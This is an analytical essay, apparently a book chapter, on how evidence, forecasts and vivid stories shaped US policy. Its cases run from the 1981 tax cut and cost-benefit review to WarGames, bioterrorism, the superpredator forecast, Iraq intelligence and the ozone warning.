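The Economic Recovery Tax Act became law in August 1981. Voteview's *Key Vote 97th Congress* gives the House vote on the final version as 282 to 95, which means many Democrats supported it. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *General Explanation of the Economic Recovery Tax Act of 1981* (1981) lists cumulative cuts in individual tax rates of 1.25 per cent in 1981, 10 per cent in 1982, 19 per cent in 1983 and 23 per cent from 1984. The act also cut the top rate from 70 to 50 per cent and let businesses deduct the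 cost of new equipment and buildings much faster.

The Joint Committee, whose staff estimate the revenue effects of tax bills for Congress, did not expect the act to pay for itself. Booth (1998), in *Projecting Federal Tax Revenues and the Effect of Changes in Tax Law*, compares its estimates with what the government later collected. Booth worked for the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which forecasts total revenue and adds the committee's estimates to its forecasts. The figures are in billions of dollars:

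| Fiscal year | Estimated effect of the 1981 act | Estimated effect of the 1982 act | CBO forecast, February 1982 | Actual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | −39 | – | 631 | 618 |
| 1983 | −95 | +18 | 652 | 601 |
| 1984 | −148 | +38 | 701 | 666 |
| 1985 | −189 | +42 | 763 | 734 |
| 1986 | −244 | +47 | 818 | 769 |
| 1987 | −294 | +54 | 882 | 854 |

The February 1982 forecast already included the expected revenue losses from the 1981 act, about $1 trillion over six years. If the cuts had paid for themselves, revenue should have come in far above that forecast. Revenue fell short of the forecast every year, even though Congress raised taxes in 1982 and again in 1984.

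This is strong evidence against the claim that the whole act would pay for itself, but it does not measure how accurate the estimates were. The recession of 1981–82 accounts for much of the shortfall. More fundamentally, as Booth explains, nobody can observe what the government would have collected without the law. He could check only whether the CBO tended to forecast too little revenue after tax cuts, as it would if it kept underestimating their benefits. He found no such pattern across nine major tax laws from 1978 to 1997.

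In The Daily Signal's *How the Laffer Curve Changed America’s Economy*, Stephen Moore, a friend of Laffer's, argues that the theory has held up well and that the Reagan years support it. Federal revenue rose from $599 billion in 1981 to $854 billion in 1987, but those figures include the effects of inflation, the recovery from the recession and later tax increases, so they cannot show that the cuts caused the rise.

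The official estimators took account of people's responses to tax rates, though supporters of tax cuts sometimes suggest otherwise. When Congress reduced the tax on capital gains in 1978, the estimators expected a loss of about $8 billion over five years, with about $2 billion of it recovered because investors would sell more assets. In effect they accepted Laffer's reasoning but expected the recovery to fall well short of the loss. A fair complaint is that their estimates left out changes in work and saving large enough to affect the whole economy.

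### The partial reversal

Thirteen months after the tax cut, Reagan signed the Tax Equity and Fiscal Responsibility Act of 1982. *Revenue Effects of Major Tax Bills*, a Treasury working paper by Tempalski, ranks the 1981 act as the biggest tax cut between 1968 and 2006 and the 1982 act as the biggest tax increase. Bloomberg View's *The Mostly Forgotten Tax Increases of 1982-1993* (2017) finds that the later increases together nearly matched or exceeded the 1981 cut, depending on the measure.

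Staff economists had more influence on this repair than on the original act. According to *The Evolution of the Role of Economics* (2016), a history of the Joint Committee's work, the committee's staff gave Congress principles in 1980 for how businesses should deduct the cost of equipment and buildings. In the 1981 act, Congress set these aside in favour of what the new administration wanted. The tax-writing committees soon became dissatisfied with the result and used the 1980 principles in 1982, 1984 and 1986.

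The 1982 act took back about two-thirds of the corporate tax cuts, by the committee's estimate, but kept the cuts in individual tax rates, which the Laffer curve had helped win support for. The cuts backed by an argument without numbers therefore stayed in place when Congress first responded to the deficit, while formal analysis mostly led to corrections in provisions that few voters had heard of.

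### Executive Order 12291 and its successors

Reagan's Executive Order 12291 told agencies, as far as the law allowed, not to regulate "unless the potential benefits to society for the regulation outweigh the potential costs". *EPA’s new way of evaluating pollution rules hands deregulators a sledgehammer* (McCabe, 2026) quotes the order and traces the requirement to Reagan's efforts to reduce the cost of regulation.

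Under the system that grew out of it, an agency planning a major rule estimates the costs and benefits of the rule and of some alternatives. It sends the analysis to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a small office within the president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The reviewers may accept the rule, ask for changes or send it back. *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?* (Hahn and Tetlock, 2008) reports that OMB reviewed 600 rules in 2006, taking an average of 56 days for each. It accepted 27 per cent unchanged and 69 per cent with changes. The agency that wants the rule writes the analysis, and the reviewers work for the president, so neither is disinterested.

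Bill Clinton replaced Reagan's order in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which is still in force. It directs agencies to consider both measurable costs and benefits and those that are hard to quantify. *A New Executive Order for Improving Federal Regulation* points out that Reagan's order had not specified which costs and benefits to count. Presidents of both parties have kept the cost-benefit requirement since. Gould (2023), a former adviser at OIRA, argues that both parties have reasons to keep it, so they fight over how it works in practice. Fraas and Morgenstern, in *Identifying the analytical implications of alternative regulatory philosophies*, note the suspicion that this bipartisan support is superficial.

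One of those fights is over Circular A-4, OMB's instructions for the analysis. The 2003 version used a default discount rate of 7 per cent, with 3 per cent as an alternative. A discount rate converts future benefits into today's money. A benefit of $1 billion in fifty years is worth about $34 million today at 7 per cent, $230 million at 3 per cent and $370 million at 2 per cent, so the choice of rate can decide whether a rule passes.

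In November 2023 the Biden administration adopted a default discount rate of 2 per cent in a new version of Circular A-4. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* notes that this version also recommended counting effects outside the United States and giving extra weight to benefits for poorer people. These choices greatly affect the social cost of carbon, which is the money value of the damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Cordes, who had reviewed the draft for OMB, agreed in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026) that the old default rate was too high. He objected to the weights because they would blend efficiency and fairness into one number, and he preferred to leave that judgement to politicians. In January 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the new version and reinstated the 2003 version.

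In 2025 Donald Trump broadened the requirement by bringing independent agencies, which regulate matters such as finance and communications, under the same review. Hahn and Tetlock had recommended this change seventeen years earlier. The White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) explains the agencies' new obligations. OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), a list of pending rules from July 2026, still applies Clinton's order and counts a rule as economically significant if it affects the economy by at least $100 million a year.

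But an agency can satisfy the requirement and still leave out most of what matters. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles. According to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), the agency said the old figures made the benefits look more certain than the evidence justified. That is a reasonable worry about a single number, but the usual remedy is to publish a range. McCabe, who wrote air-quality rules at the agency under Barack Obama, objects that officials now have the costs in dollars but no comparable figure for the benefits.

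The change matters for repeals as well as new rules. When an agency repeals a pollution limit, the lost health benefits are a cost of the repeal, and leaving them out understates that cost. By July 2026, the administration was preparing 702 regulatory cuts across the government (Korte, 2026, *Trump ramps up war on regulations with 702 cuts in pipeline*).

### Why Congress does not have to do the sums

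These orders bind agencies writing rules but not Congress, which may pass a statute without any estimate of whether it will do more good than harm. The CBO and the Joint Committee give members estimates, but these mainly describe effects on the federal budget. An estimate that a bill would cost the Treasury $5 billion does not show whether the public would gain $1 billion or $50 billion from it.

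Hahn and Tetlock cite the Airport Noise and Capacity Act of 1990 as an example. In it, Congress required airlines to retire noisy aircraft early. Three economists, Steven Morrison, Clifford Winston and Tara Watson, calculated in 1999 that this would cost about $10 billion. They used the effect of noise on house prices to value the reduction in noise at about $5 billion, and proposed an alternative that could have produced a net gain of $200 million. If an agency had made the same policy on its own, it would probably have had to do this calculation before the airlines scrapped the planes.

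Congress can also tell agencies to decide on grounds other than costs and benefits. Sinden (2014), in *Formality and Informality*, observes that federal environmental statutes have largely rejected cost-benefit analysis for setting standards, and instead tell agencies to consider what is feasible or what protects public health. The agency still prepares a cost-benefit analysis for OIRA, but the law might not let it choose the option with the highest net benefit. Mondaq suggests that legislators avoided a cost-benefit test for clean air because people recoil from putting a price on life.

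The division produces odd results in tax policy. Congress could cut taxes by an estimated $1 trillion in 1981 based on any arguments it chose, yet Treasury officials who write detailed tax rules in 2026 have to satisfy a cost-benefit requirement. *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck 2026) reports that Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center argued in November 2026 for exempting tax and transfer rules. A rule that mainly moves money from one group to another has roughly equal gains and losses in a standard analysis, but people argue about who should get the money.

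### Leaded petrol

The requirement's best-known success was the tightening of limits on lead in petrol. When Reagan took office, his administration wanted to eliminate the limits, but by 1985 it had made them much stricter. Christopher DeMuth, who led OMB's review of the rule, later recalled that "a very fine piece of analysis persuaded everyone" that lead did far more harm than they had thought.

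EPA's first estimate showed such a large net benefit that the agency quickly organised a more detailed one. Hahn and Tetlock give the results in 1983 dollars over four years. Lower blood pressure in adults would be worth more than $18 billion in avoided medical costs, lost wages and deaths. Having fewer children with dangerous levels of lead in their blood would save almost $2 billion in treatment and remedial education. Motorists would save about $3 billion on maintenance, because lead wore out exhausts and spark plugs. Preventing the damage leaded petrol did to the pollution controls in newer cars would save another $600 million. The costs were estimated at less than $2 billion, using a model of the refining industry.

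The blood-pressure figure was the largest and probably the easiest to dispute, because it depended on linking lead to blood pressure and blood pressure to deaths. But without it the benefits still came to about $5.6 billion, almost three times the cost.

The analysis also improved the rule's design. Refiners could already trade permits to use lead, and the model showed that letting them save permits for later would cut costs by another $200 million.

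### How often analysis changes a rule

Leaded petrol is one case, and economists like to cite it for the same reason that other people like to cite Einstein's letter. Hahn and Tetlock looked for evidence of a general effect by reviewing studies of many rules. Most of what they found was discouraging:

- **Missing numbers:** Among 74 analyses of environmental rules, 69 per cent gave no quantitative information on net benefits. On a checklist of 76 items, analyses averaged 30.0 up to 1990 and 30.5 afterwards, so they hardly improved.
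- **Rules that fail the test:** Among 95 major rules from 1995 to 2005 with substantial costs and benefits in money, 14 probably cost more than they were worth, by the agencies' own figures.
- **Weak screening:** Among 69 rules proposed between 1967 and 1991, the ones the government rejected cost only slightly more per life saved than the ones it adopted.
- **Favourable case studies:** In 12 environmental rules, the economists involved all thought their analysis had improved the rule. They reported lower costs in all 12 and higher benefits in five.

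The last group is the most encouraging, but the economists were judging their own work. Even they thought analysis usually helped settle details, such as how strict a limit should be, and seldom changed how officials saw the problem. Hahn and Tetlock found no evidence of a significant general impact, and only anecdotal evidence that analysis had made a difference.

They supported the requirement anyway. An agency may drop a bad idea before proposing it because it knows the analysis would be embarrassing, and such a rule would never appear in the statistics. Review also costs little, perhaps $100 million a year for the whole government by their rough estimate, while improving a single large rule can be worth billions. This is a sensible case for keeping the requirement, though it is largely an informal argument, as they more or less admit.

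The American analyses were at least better than the European ones. Andrea Renda studied 70 impact assessments, the European Commission's analyses of its major proposals, and found that only 19 per cent gave a best estimate of total costs, compared with 65 per cent in the American sample. A later study, *The Quality and Use of Regulatory Analysis in 2008*, scored the analyses for a year of major American proposals and found their average quality somewhat better than in earlier studies, but still not high.

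In *The triumph of regulatory politics*, Shapiro and Morrall (2012) tested whether rules with fuller analyses were better. Both had worked at OIRA and favoured cost-benefit analysis. They compared the amount of information in each analysis with the rule's net benefits for 109 economically significant rules issued between 2000 and 2009, and found little correlation.

Political prominence was a better predictor of a rule's net benefits. Shapiro and Morrall counted a rule as politically prominent if it drew an above-median number of public comments or came out in the last six months of an administration. *Appreciating the Politics Inside Benefit-Cost Analysis* (The Regulatory Review, 2012) reports that 17 of 25 rules with neither feature had above-median net benefits, while 30 of 44 rules with at least one were below the median. Rules with net benefits between zero and $100 million also had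 thinner analyses, and Shapiro and Morrall suspect that some agencies cut corners to show a positive net benefit.

The study judges a rule by the net benefit the agency itself estimated, so an agency that exaggerates benefits will seem to have written a better rule. Checking what happened afterwards would be more reliable, but Lutter (2013), in *Regulatory policy*, found only five rules with retrospective analyses that met his standards, all from the road safety agency. The finding about politics may also partly reflect the kinds of rules that attract attention. Still, if analysis often decided what agencies did, one would expect the fuller analyses to show some advantage.

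### Break-even analysis

Scientists could measure the effects of lead in petrol, but after the attacks of 11 September 2001, agencies began writing security rules whose main benefit was to prevent an attack that might never come. OMB (2003) asked the public how agencies could better forecast the anti-terrorism benefits of such rules and count their costs, including lost time and privacy, and nobody had a good answer. In 2003 and 2004 the government issued rules, many of them on homeland security or the environment, that cost more than $3 billion in total, without putting a money value on their benefits.

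Break-even analysis works around the missing probability. Instead of estimating how likely an attack is, the analyst calculates how likely it would have to be for the rule to be worth its cost. Let p be the yearly probability of an attack without the rule, L the loss if it happens, and r the fraction by which the rule reduces the probability. The expected benefit each year is p × r × L. If the rule costs C a year, the benefit equals the cost when:

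p* = C / (r × L)

Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and would halve the probability of an attack that would cause $100 billion in losses. The break-even probability, p*, is then 1/(0.5 × 100), or 0.02. The rule is worthwhile if, without it, the chance of such an attack is more than 2 per cent a year, or about 18 per cent over ten years. An official who cannot give a probability may still be able to judge whether it is above or below 2 per cent a year.

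The calculation does not show whether the true probability is above 2 per cent. It also requires a value for r, which for most security measures is as much a guess as p. If the rule prevents one attack in ten instead of one in two, the break-even probability rises to 10 per cent a year. Terrorists may also respond to guards at one target by choosing another, so a rule can halve the risk to airports but reduce the risk to the whole country by much less.

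Agencies can go wrong by using the same possible attack to justify several rules. Suppose the true probability of an attack is 2 per cent, and a first rule costing $1 billion a year reduces it to 1 per cent and just breaks even. A second rule that costs the same and halves the remaining risk prevents only $500 million a year in expected losses, so it is not worth adopting. An analyst who evaluates the second rule as if the first did not exist will approve both.

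The formula also favours action against the largest imaginable losses. If the loss is $10 trillion instead of $100 billion, p* falls to one in 5,000 a year, and it would be far smaller for the end of humanity. An advocate can justify almost any expense by choosing a terrible enough outcome and assuming that the measure would halve its probability. The sceptic should then ask about r, because a measure that does nothing to prevent a catastrophe is not worth its cost, however large the catastrophe.

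## Crime, bioterrorism and Iraq: stories and forecasts that changed policy, 1983–2003

Reagan's cost-benefit order applied to regulations, but much of what a government does about crime, terrorism and war is not regulation. On those subjects, officials could act on a film, a novel or a professor's forecast without having to estimate what the action would achieve.

### WarGames and the computer security directive

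In the film *WarGames*, a teenager looking for video games dials into the computer of NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks on North America, and nearly starts a nuclear war. Reagan watched it at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016) describes how he retold the plot to his advisers and 16 members of Congress at a White House meeting on arms control the following Wednesday. He asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. A week later Vessey told him "the problem is much worse than you think". In September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security of government computers.

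Some of this is well documented. The Reagan Library's *Briefing Papers for President's Scheduled Appointments* (1983) list Vessey among the participants and name the 16 members of Congress who came. Reagan's *Diary Entry* (1983) for that day records the arms talks and a visit by a basketball team but doesn't mention the film. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched the film with Reagan, confirms that Reagan brought it up with the congressmen, and remembers Nancy Reagan asking when it ended whether it could really happen. The account of Vessey's reply probably comes from interviews Kaplan did some thirty years later. Many people have retold the story since, but at least one retelling, New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration*, relies on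 Kaplan's book and so adds no independent evidence.

The government's files show a more ordinary process. On 13 June, five days after the meeting, Reagan signed the White House's *National Security Telecommunications Policy* (1983), which officials must have been preparing before the film came out. In late August a small group began to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. Their early draft survives as the CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983). The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, had written a version that also covered computers. A CIA official noted that this "significantly changes the scope" of the policy. Neither the draft nor its attached note mentions *WarGames*.

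The NSA may have added computers to the draft directive because of Reagan's question, or because of the news that summer that young hackers from Milwaukee had got into a computer at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The CIA then had computers removed from the draft, and in February 1984 one of its officials complained that the NSA had put back "all the things we were against", according to CIA notes from that winter. CIA staff feared that the NSA would gain the main say over how the whole government used its computers. The agencies settled the directive's content by bargaining over their powers, which they could have done without the film.

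The film was also more realistic than it looked. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned in 1967 that anyone with the right skills could break into a computer network with many users. While writing *WarGames*, its screenwriters asked him whether a boy could reach NORAD by telephone. Ware told them that some officers left a line open so that they could work from home at weekends. Vessey got his answer from Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who knew that the NSA was already breaking into Soviet and Chinese systems. The Pentagon had asked Ware to lead a study of the problem, which he finished in 1970, so Kaplan is a little unfair to write that Ware's warnings had gone unheeded. Still, *WarGames* probably brought the issue to the president, which Ware's papers had not done. Forty years later, aides told a similar story about Joe Biden, artificial intelligence and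 a *Mission: Impossible* film.

*The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (GAO, 1985), a report by Congress's auditors, called the directive "a positive step". But the directive gave the NSA, which was not supposed to spy on Americans, authority over civilian computers. Representative Jack Brooks of Texas objected to a president granting this authority by secret decree, and in 1987 Congress passed a law that took most of it away.

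### The Cobra Event and Clinton's biodefence budget

In Richard Preston's 1997 novel *The Cobra Event*, a terrorist releases a genetically engineered virus in New York. Bill Clinton read it, and on 10 April 1998 he met scientists and cabinet members to discuss biological attacks. The scholar Martha Crenshaw, quoted in Time, wrote that he held the meeting because he had read the novel. According to the National Library of Medicine's *White House Roundtable on Biological Warfare Preparation* (1998), those present included the geneticists Joshua Lederberg and Craig Venter, the secretaries of defence and health, and the attorney general.

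The experts' recommendations included a national stockpile of vaccines and antibiotics. In June Clinton asked Congress for nearly $300 million more for defence against biological attack, and Congress approved $51 million to start the stockpile. According to a 2013 article excerpted on Slashdot, the deliberations that followed his reading led to a fourfold increase in biodefence spending, to more than $400 million a year by the time he left office.

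That account gives the novel too much credit, because earlier events could easily explain Clinton's interest in bioterrorism. In 1995 a Japanese sect killed people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground, and Iraq admitted to producing biological weapons. In 1996 Congress started paying to train American cities for such attacks. Without the book, though, Clinton might not have called that meeting when he did.

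MIT Technology Review's *Science-Fiction Policy* (1998) called the spending an exaggerated response to a work of fiction. Clinton did consult specialists before he asked for money, which partly answers that criticism. But they already worked on the danger, and one of them, Thomas Monath, was an executive at a vaccine company. Another, Lederberg, had reportedly advised Preston on the novel and persuaded him to replace anthrax with a less plausible virus. If so, Clinton was checking the story with someone who had helped shape it. None of this makes their advice wrong, but the meeting was a poor way to find out whether the money would do more good against influenza or tuberculosis.

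In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed anthrax to journalists and senators, killing five people. The government used the stockpile to supply antibiotics to thousands of others who might have been exposed. The attack was much smaller than the one in Preston's novel and used the weapon he had reportedly left out. The stockpile was still useful because antibiotics work whether or not anyone predicted the attack correctly.

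### The superpredator forecast

The political scientist John DiIulio, then at Princeton, offered numbers as well as a story. In May 1995 he was telling audiences in Washington that the country would soon have half a million more teenage boys, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Crime Doctor Is In*. That November he published *The Coming of the Super-Predators* in the Weekly Standard, now available from the Washington Examiner. He described boys who had no concept of the future, placed no value on their victims' lives and would kill over a slight. Prosecutors, policemen and prisoners had told him that the youngest offenders were the worst they had seen.

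The forecast, which he credited to the political scientist James Q. Wilson, took one line:

500,000 additional boys aged 14 to 17 by 2000 × 6% = 30,000 additional "murderers, rapists, and muggers"

The multiplication is right, but DiIulio used the share of boys who were often in trouble as the share who were dangerous. The 6 per cent came from a study of about 10,000 boys born in 1945 who grew up in Philadelphia. About 6 per cent of them had five or more recorded offences before they turned 18, and this group accounted for over half of all the offences in the study. But an offence meant a recorded contact with the police, which could be for a minor theft or disorderly conduct, so a boy with five offences was not necessarily a mugger or a murderer.

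Other figures available at the time produced lower estimates. The sociologist Delbert Elliott followed a national sample of 1,725 boys and girls and found 32 frequent violent offenders, or just under 2 per cent, according to the Hoover Institution. If all 32 were boys and boys made up half the sample, the share among boys was about 3.7 per cent, which would cut the forecast from 30,000 to 18,500. The American Prospect reported that police arrested 470 of every 100,000 young people aged 10 to 17 for violent crimes. At that rate, 500,000 boys would add 2,350 arrests a year. Older boys are arrested more often than girls or younger children, but even at three times the rate the total would be about 7,000. This estimate is low because arrests miss many crimes, but the gap shows that the forecast depended heavily on the choice of 6 per cent.

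The forecast was also less alarming than it sounded. The United States already had roughly 7.5 million boys aged 14 to 17. If 6 per cent of them were predators, there were already 450,000, and another 30,000 over five years would be an increase of less than 7 per cent. City Journal's *My Black Crime Problem and Ours* gave a larger forecast, in which 4.5 million more males aged 17 or under by 2010 would mean 270,000 more "young predators". Many of those 4.5 million would still be toddlers or primary school pupils. The legal scholar Franklin Zimring pointed out that by this reasoning the country already had 1.9 million juvenile superpredators, so the increase would hardly be noticeable.

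A 7 per cent increase would lead to catastrophe only if each generation of criminal boys was much worse than the last, and DiIulio wrote that each was about three times as dangerous as the one before. The only evidence he gave was that persistent offenders born in Philadelphia in 1958 had each committed about three times as much serious crime as those born in 1945. A comparison of two groups in one city cannot establish a rule for every generation. He explained why the trend would continue with a theory of "moral poverty", which held that more and more children were growing up without loving and responsible adults.

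His own figures gave reason to doubt the demographic part. Between 1985 and 1992, the rate at which boys aged 14 to 17 committed murder rose by about 50 per cent among whites and by more than 300 per cent among blacks, while the number of teenagers fell. So the number of boys had little to do with the rise. Guns were a more likely cause. Brookings' *Defining Criminality Up* reports that gun homicides by juveniles had nearly tripled since 1983. If guns and the crack trade could raise the murder rate that quickly, it could also fall quickly.

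Juvenile violent crime was already falling when the article appeared. The rate at which police arrested juveniles for violent crimes peaked in 1994 and was about 40 per cent lower by 2000. The arrest rate for murder fell by about three quarters from its peak in 1993. The number of teenage boys grew as forecast, but the predicted increase in violent offenders did not occur.

### Did the forecast produce the laws?

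The timing of the laws that sent more teenagers to adult courts fits badly with the common claim that the superpredator forecast caused them. In a 1996 survey for the Justice Department, Patricia Torbet and colleagues found that 40 states had made it easier to try minors as adults between 1992 and 1995. A later report from the department put the number at 45 for 1992 to 1997, so at most a handful of states made their first such change after 1995. Most state legislatures finish their work by early summer, so many of the 1995 laws probably also passed before DiIulio was well known for the idea.

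Legislators passed the laws mostly in response to actual killings. The forecast gave them a reason to keep those laws and toughen them, because it presented a wave of violence that was about to end as the start of something worse. It also gave the danger a name, "superpredator", which people applied mainly to black boys. DiIulio wrote that the trouble would be greatest in black inner-city neighbourhoods. City Journal's *Don't Drop Your Guard Yet* repeated the 30,000 figure as a warning to anyone encouraged by falling crime.

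DiIulio thought the country would need to lock up at least 150,000 juveniles, compared with about 58,000 in 1991, but his "one big idea" was to give public money to churches that could look after children at risk. He ended with the slogan "Build churches, not jails". Legislators took up the punitive part of his advice, which they were already following.

Arrests began to fall before most of the new laws could have had much effect, and crime by adults fell as well, which weakens the argument that the laws prevented the wave. In 2007 a task force of health experts that reviewed the studies for the Centers for Disease Control concluded that sending juveniles to adult courts tends to make them more violent afterwards.

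The retractions came too late to affect the laws. In 2001 DiIulio, then working for George W. Bush, told the New York Times that he regretted the theory and wished he had argued for prevention. The same year, the US Surgeon General reported no evidence that the violent youths of the early 1990s had been more frequent or more vicious offenders than earlier ones. DiIulio and the criminologist James Fox, who had issued similar warnings, later joined other scholars in telling the Supreme Court that the predictions had been wrong. In 2012 the court ruled that states could not make life without parole mandatory for juvenile murderers. Fox told Retro Report that he had deliberately used strong language to warn of what might happen if the country did not react quickly.

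### Iraq's weapons and the missing caveats

In September 2002, members of the US Senate realised that they might soon vote on a war with Iraq without having received a formal assessment of its weapons. The intelligence agencies produced one, a National Intelligence Estimate, in about three weeks, relying on expert judgement rather than a formal model. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade.

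The classified version was fairly open about some of its weaknesses. It said the agencies lacked specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's weapons programmes. It expressed low confidence in its judgements about when Saddam Hussein would use such weapons and whether he would share them with al-Qaeda. The State Department's intelligence office dissented on the nuclear programme, finding no compelling case that Iraq was trying to build a bomb. Most agencies thought the aluminium tubes Iraq had been buying were for enriching uranium. The Energy Department, which had the government's best experts on the subject, thought they were probably for something else. After the war, investigators concluded that they were for artillery rockets.

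Most of this was missing from the public version, which the CIA released on 4 October. It omitted phrases such as "we judge", so opinions read as facts. The classified estimate of Iraq's chemical stockpile came with an admission of "little specific information", which the public version left out. The public version mentioned a disagreement about the tubes but not which agency disagreed, so readers could not know that the dissenters were the specialists. Senators could read the full document in a secure room, but the Washington Post later reported that no more than six had read past the summary. Congress authorised the war a week after the public version came out.

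Officials went further. Vice-President Dick Cheney had already said in August 2002 that there was "no doubt" that Saddam had weapons of mass destruction. In October Bush warned against waiting for proof that might come as a mushroom cloud. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. His source, an Iraqi defector in Germany code-named Curveball, had made them up.

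American troops invaded in March and found no stockpiles. The Iraq Survey Group, which led the search, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The Senate's intelligence committee found that most of the main judgements went beyond the underlying evidence. A presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons, though it found no sign that politicians had made them change those judgements. In Britain, where the government had published its own dossier, Lord Butler's 2004 review found that the public text left out warnings about how thin the intelligence was.

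The caveats alone would probably not have prevented the mistake, because the agencies had "high confidence" in the false central claim that Iraq had these weapons and was making more. A senator who read every page would have come away with more doubts about the nuclear programme but probably none about the chemical weapons. The analysts remembered that Saddam had hidden weapons from inspectors in the early 1990s, so they took the lack of evidence in 2002 as a sign that he was hiding them again.

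The Senate committee also criticised what it called layering, in which analysts built new assessments on old ones without carrying the uncertainty forward. Suppose a conclusion depends on four judgements in a row, each 80 per cent likely to be right if the earlier ones are. The chance that all four are right is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent, but an analyst who treats each judgement as settled before making the next will put it at 80 per cent.

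### The one percent doctrine

The journalist Ron Suskind described another way of dealing with uncertainty in his 2006 book *The One Percent Doctrine*. By his account, CIA officers told Cheney in November 2001 that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. Cheney replied that if there was a 1 per cent chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response".

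Cheney's rule is easy to confuse with the sensible idea that a small chance of an enormous disaster deserves attention. Applying that idea means comparing the cost of preventing an attack with the expected loss, which is the probability of the attack times the damage it would do. If an attack would cost $1 trillion and has a 1 per cent chance of happening, the expected loss is $10 billion. It makes sense to pay up to $10 billion for a measure that would remove the danger, and less for one that would only reduce it. Cheney's rule treats the 1 per cent chance as a certainty, so it justifies spending up to $1 trillion, a hundred times as much.

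| Probability of the attack | Most worth paying if weighed by the stakes | Most worth paying under the doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 billion | $1 trillion |
| 10% | $100 billion | $1 trillion |
| 50% | $500 billion | $1 trillion |

If a government treats every threat with a probability of at least 1 per cent as certain, evidence does not affect its response once a threat reaches that level. Inspectors who searched a country and brought the probability down from 50 per cent to 1 per cent would have changed nothing. The government also cannot decide which of thirty such threats to deal with first, because it has to treat them all as equally likely.

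The rule also contradicts itself when the response is dangerous. In 2002 there was surely at least a 1 per cent chance that invading Iraq would scatter whatever weapons it had and let terrorists pick them up. Under the doctrine, an official would have to treat that as a certainty too, and so would have to both invade and not invade. In practice people apply the rule to the danger but forget to apply it to the remedy. The war killed nearly 4,500 American soldiers and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

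Cheney may have meant something narrower, that officials should investigate the scientists as urgently as if the report were true. That would have been reasonable, since questioning a few scientists takes little effort and the stakes were high. Break-even analysis would have supported it even if the report had far less than a 1 per cent chance of being true. Suskind presents the doctrine as a guide to the whole war on terror, including Iraq, but Cheney publicly argued for the invasion on the grounds that Iraq had the weapons, rather than that there was a small chance it did.

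### Nobody had the job of checking

Most of the remedies in these cases existed before the stories that helped win support for them. The NSA already wanted authority over government computers, states were already sending more teenagers to adult courts, and US law had made removing Saddam a policy goal in 1998. A frightening story about a boy, a virus or a mushroom cloud gave officials a reason to act on them now. Officials did not always move quickly. The computer directive took fifteen months, but the agencies spent that time arguing more about power than about the size of the threat.

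No one also had the job of testing the claims and making the people in charge respond to the results. Reagan asked whether *WarGames* was realistic and got a correct answer, but it came from Latham, a former NSA analyst who then drafted a directive that put the NSA in charge. Clinton got his advice from people who worked on biological weapons. An assistant could have calculated in an afternoon that the superpredator forecast implied a rise of only 7 per cent, but no legislature was required to ask for the calculation. On Iraq, specialists in the Energy Department correctly assessed the most important piece of nuclear evidence, but the public version did not identify them.

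These are famous cases, so they can't show how often vivid stories mislead governments, but they do show that a mistake does much less harm when officials can reverse the policy or when the policy is useful anyway. Congress took back most of the NSA's new authority a little over three years after the directive, and the antibiotics worked on anthrax. But the teenagers whom states sent to adult prisons in the 1990s had often served many years by the time DiIulio and Fox told the Supreme Court that the forecast had been wrong.

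## Ozone, climate and Covid-19: warnings that came with models, 1974–2026

Unlike the people who warned about superpredators and Iraqi weapons, the scientists who warned about the ozone layer, the climate and Covid-19 had models that opponents could examine and criticize. Cowen holds up the climate and Covid-19 models as examples for people who worry about AI. The history of these three warnings only partly supports the view that models are what persuade governments. If that view is right, the warnings should have succeeded quickly, and support for action should have grown as the models improved.

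### How CFCs destroy ozone

In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a paper in Nature about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. CFCs hardly react with anything, which makes them safe to handle, but it also means that nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. Molina and Rowland estimated that they would last 40 to 150 years, long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ozone absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. At that height the light is strong enough to split a CFC molecule and release a chlorine atom, which then reacts in two steps:

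Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Together the two reactions turn an ozone molecule and a loose oxygen atom into ordinary oxygen. The chlorine atom comes out unchanged and can repeat this perhaps 100,000 times before another reaction removes it.

The warning rested on laboratory chemistry and a calculation, and nobody had observed any loss of ozone, but it had an effect in the United States within four years. In 1977 Congress gave the EPA power over gases that might harm the ozone layer, and in 1978 the government banned CFCs in most spray cans. Spray cans were the cheap part of the problem to fix, because manufacturers could switch to hydrocarbons, which cost less, and many customers had already stopped buying cans with CFCs. The ban did not cover refrigerators, air conditioners or foam.

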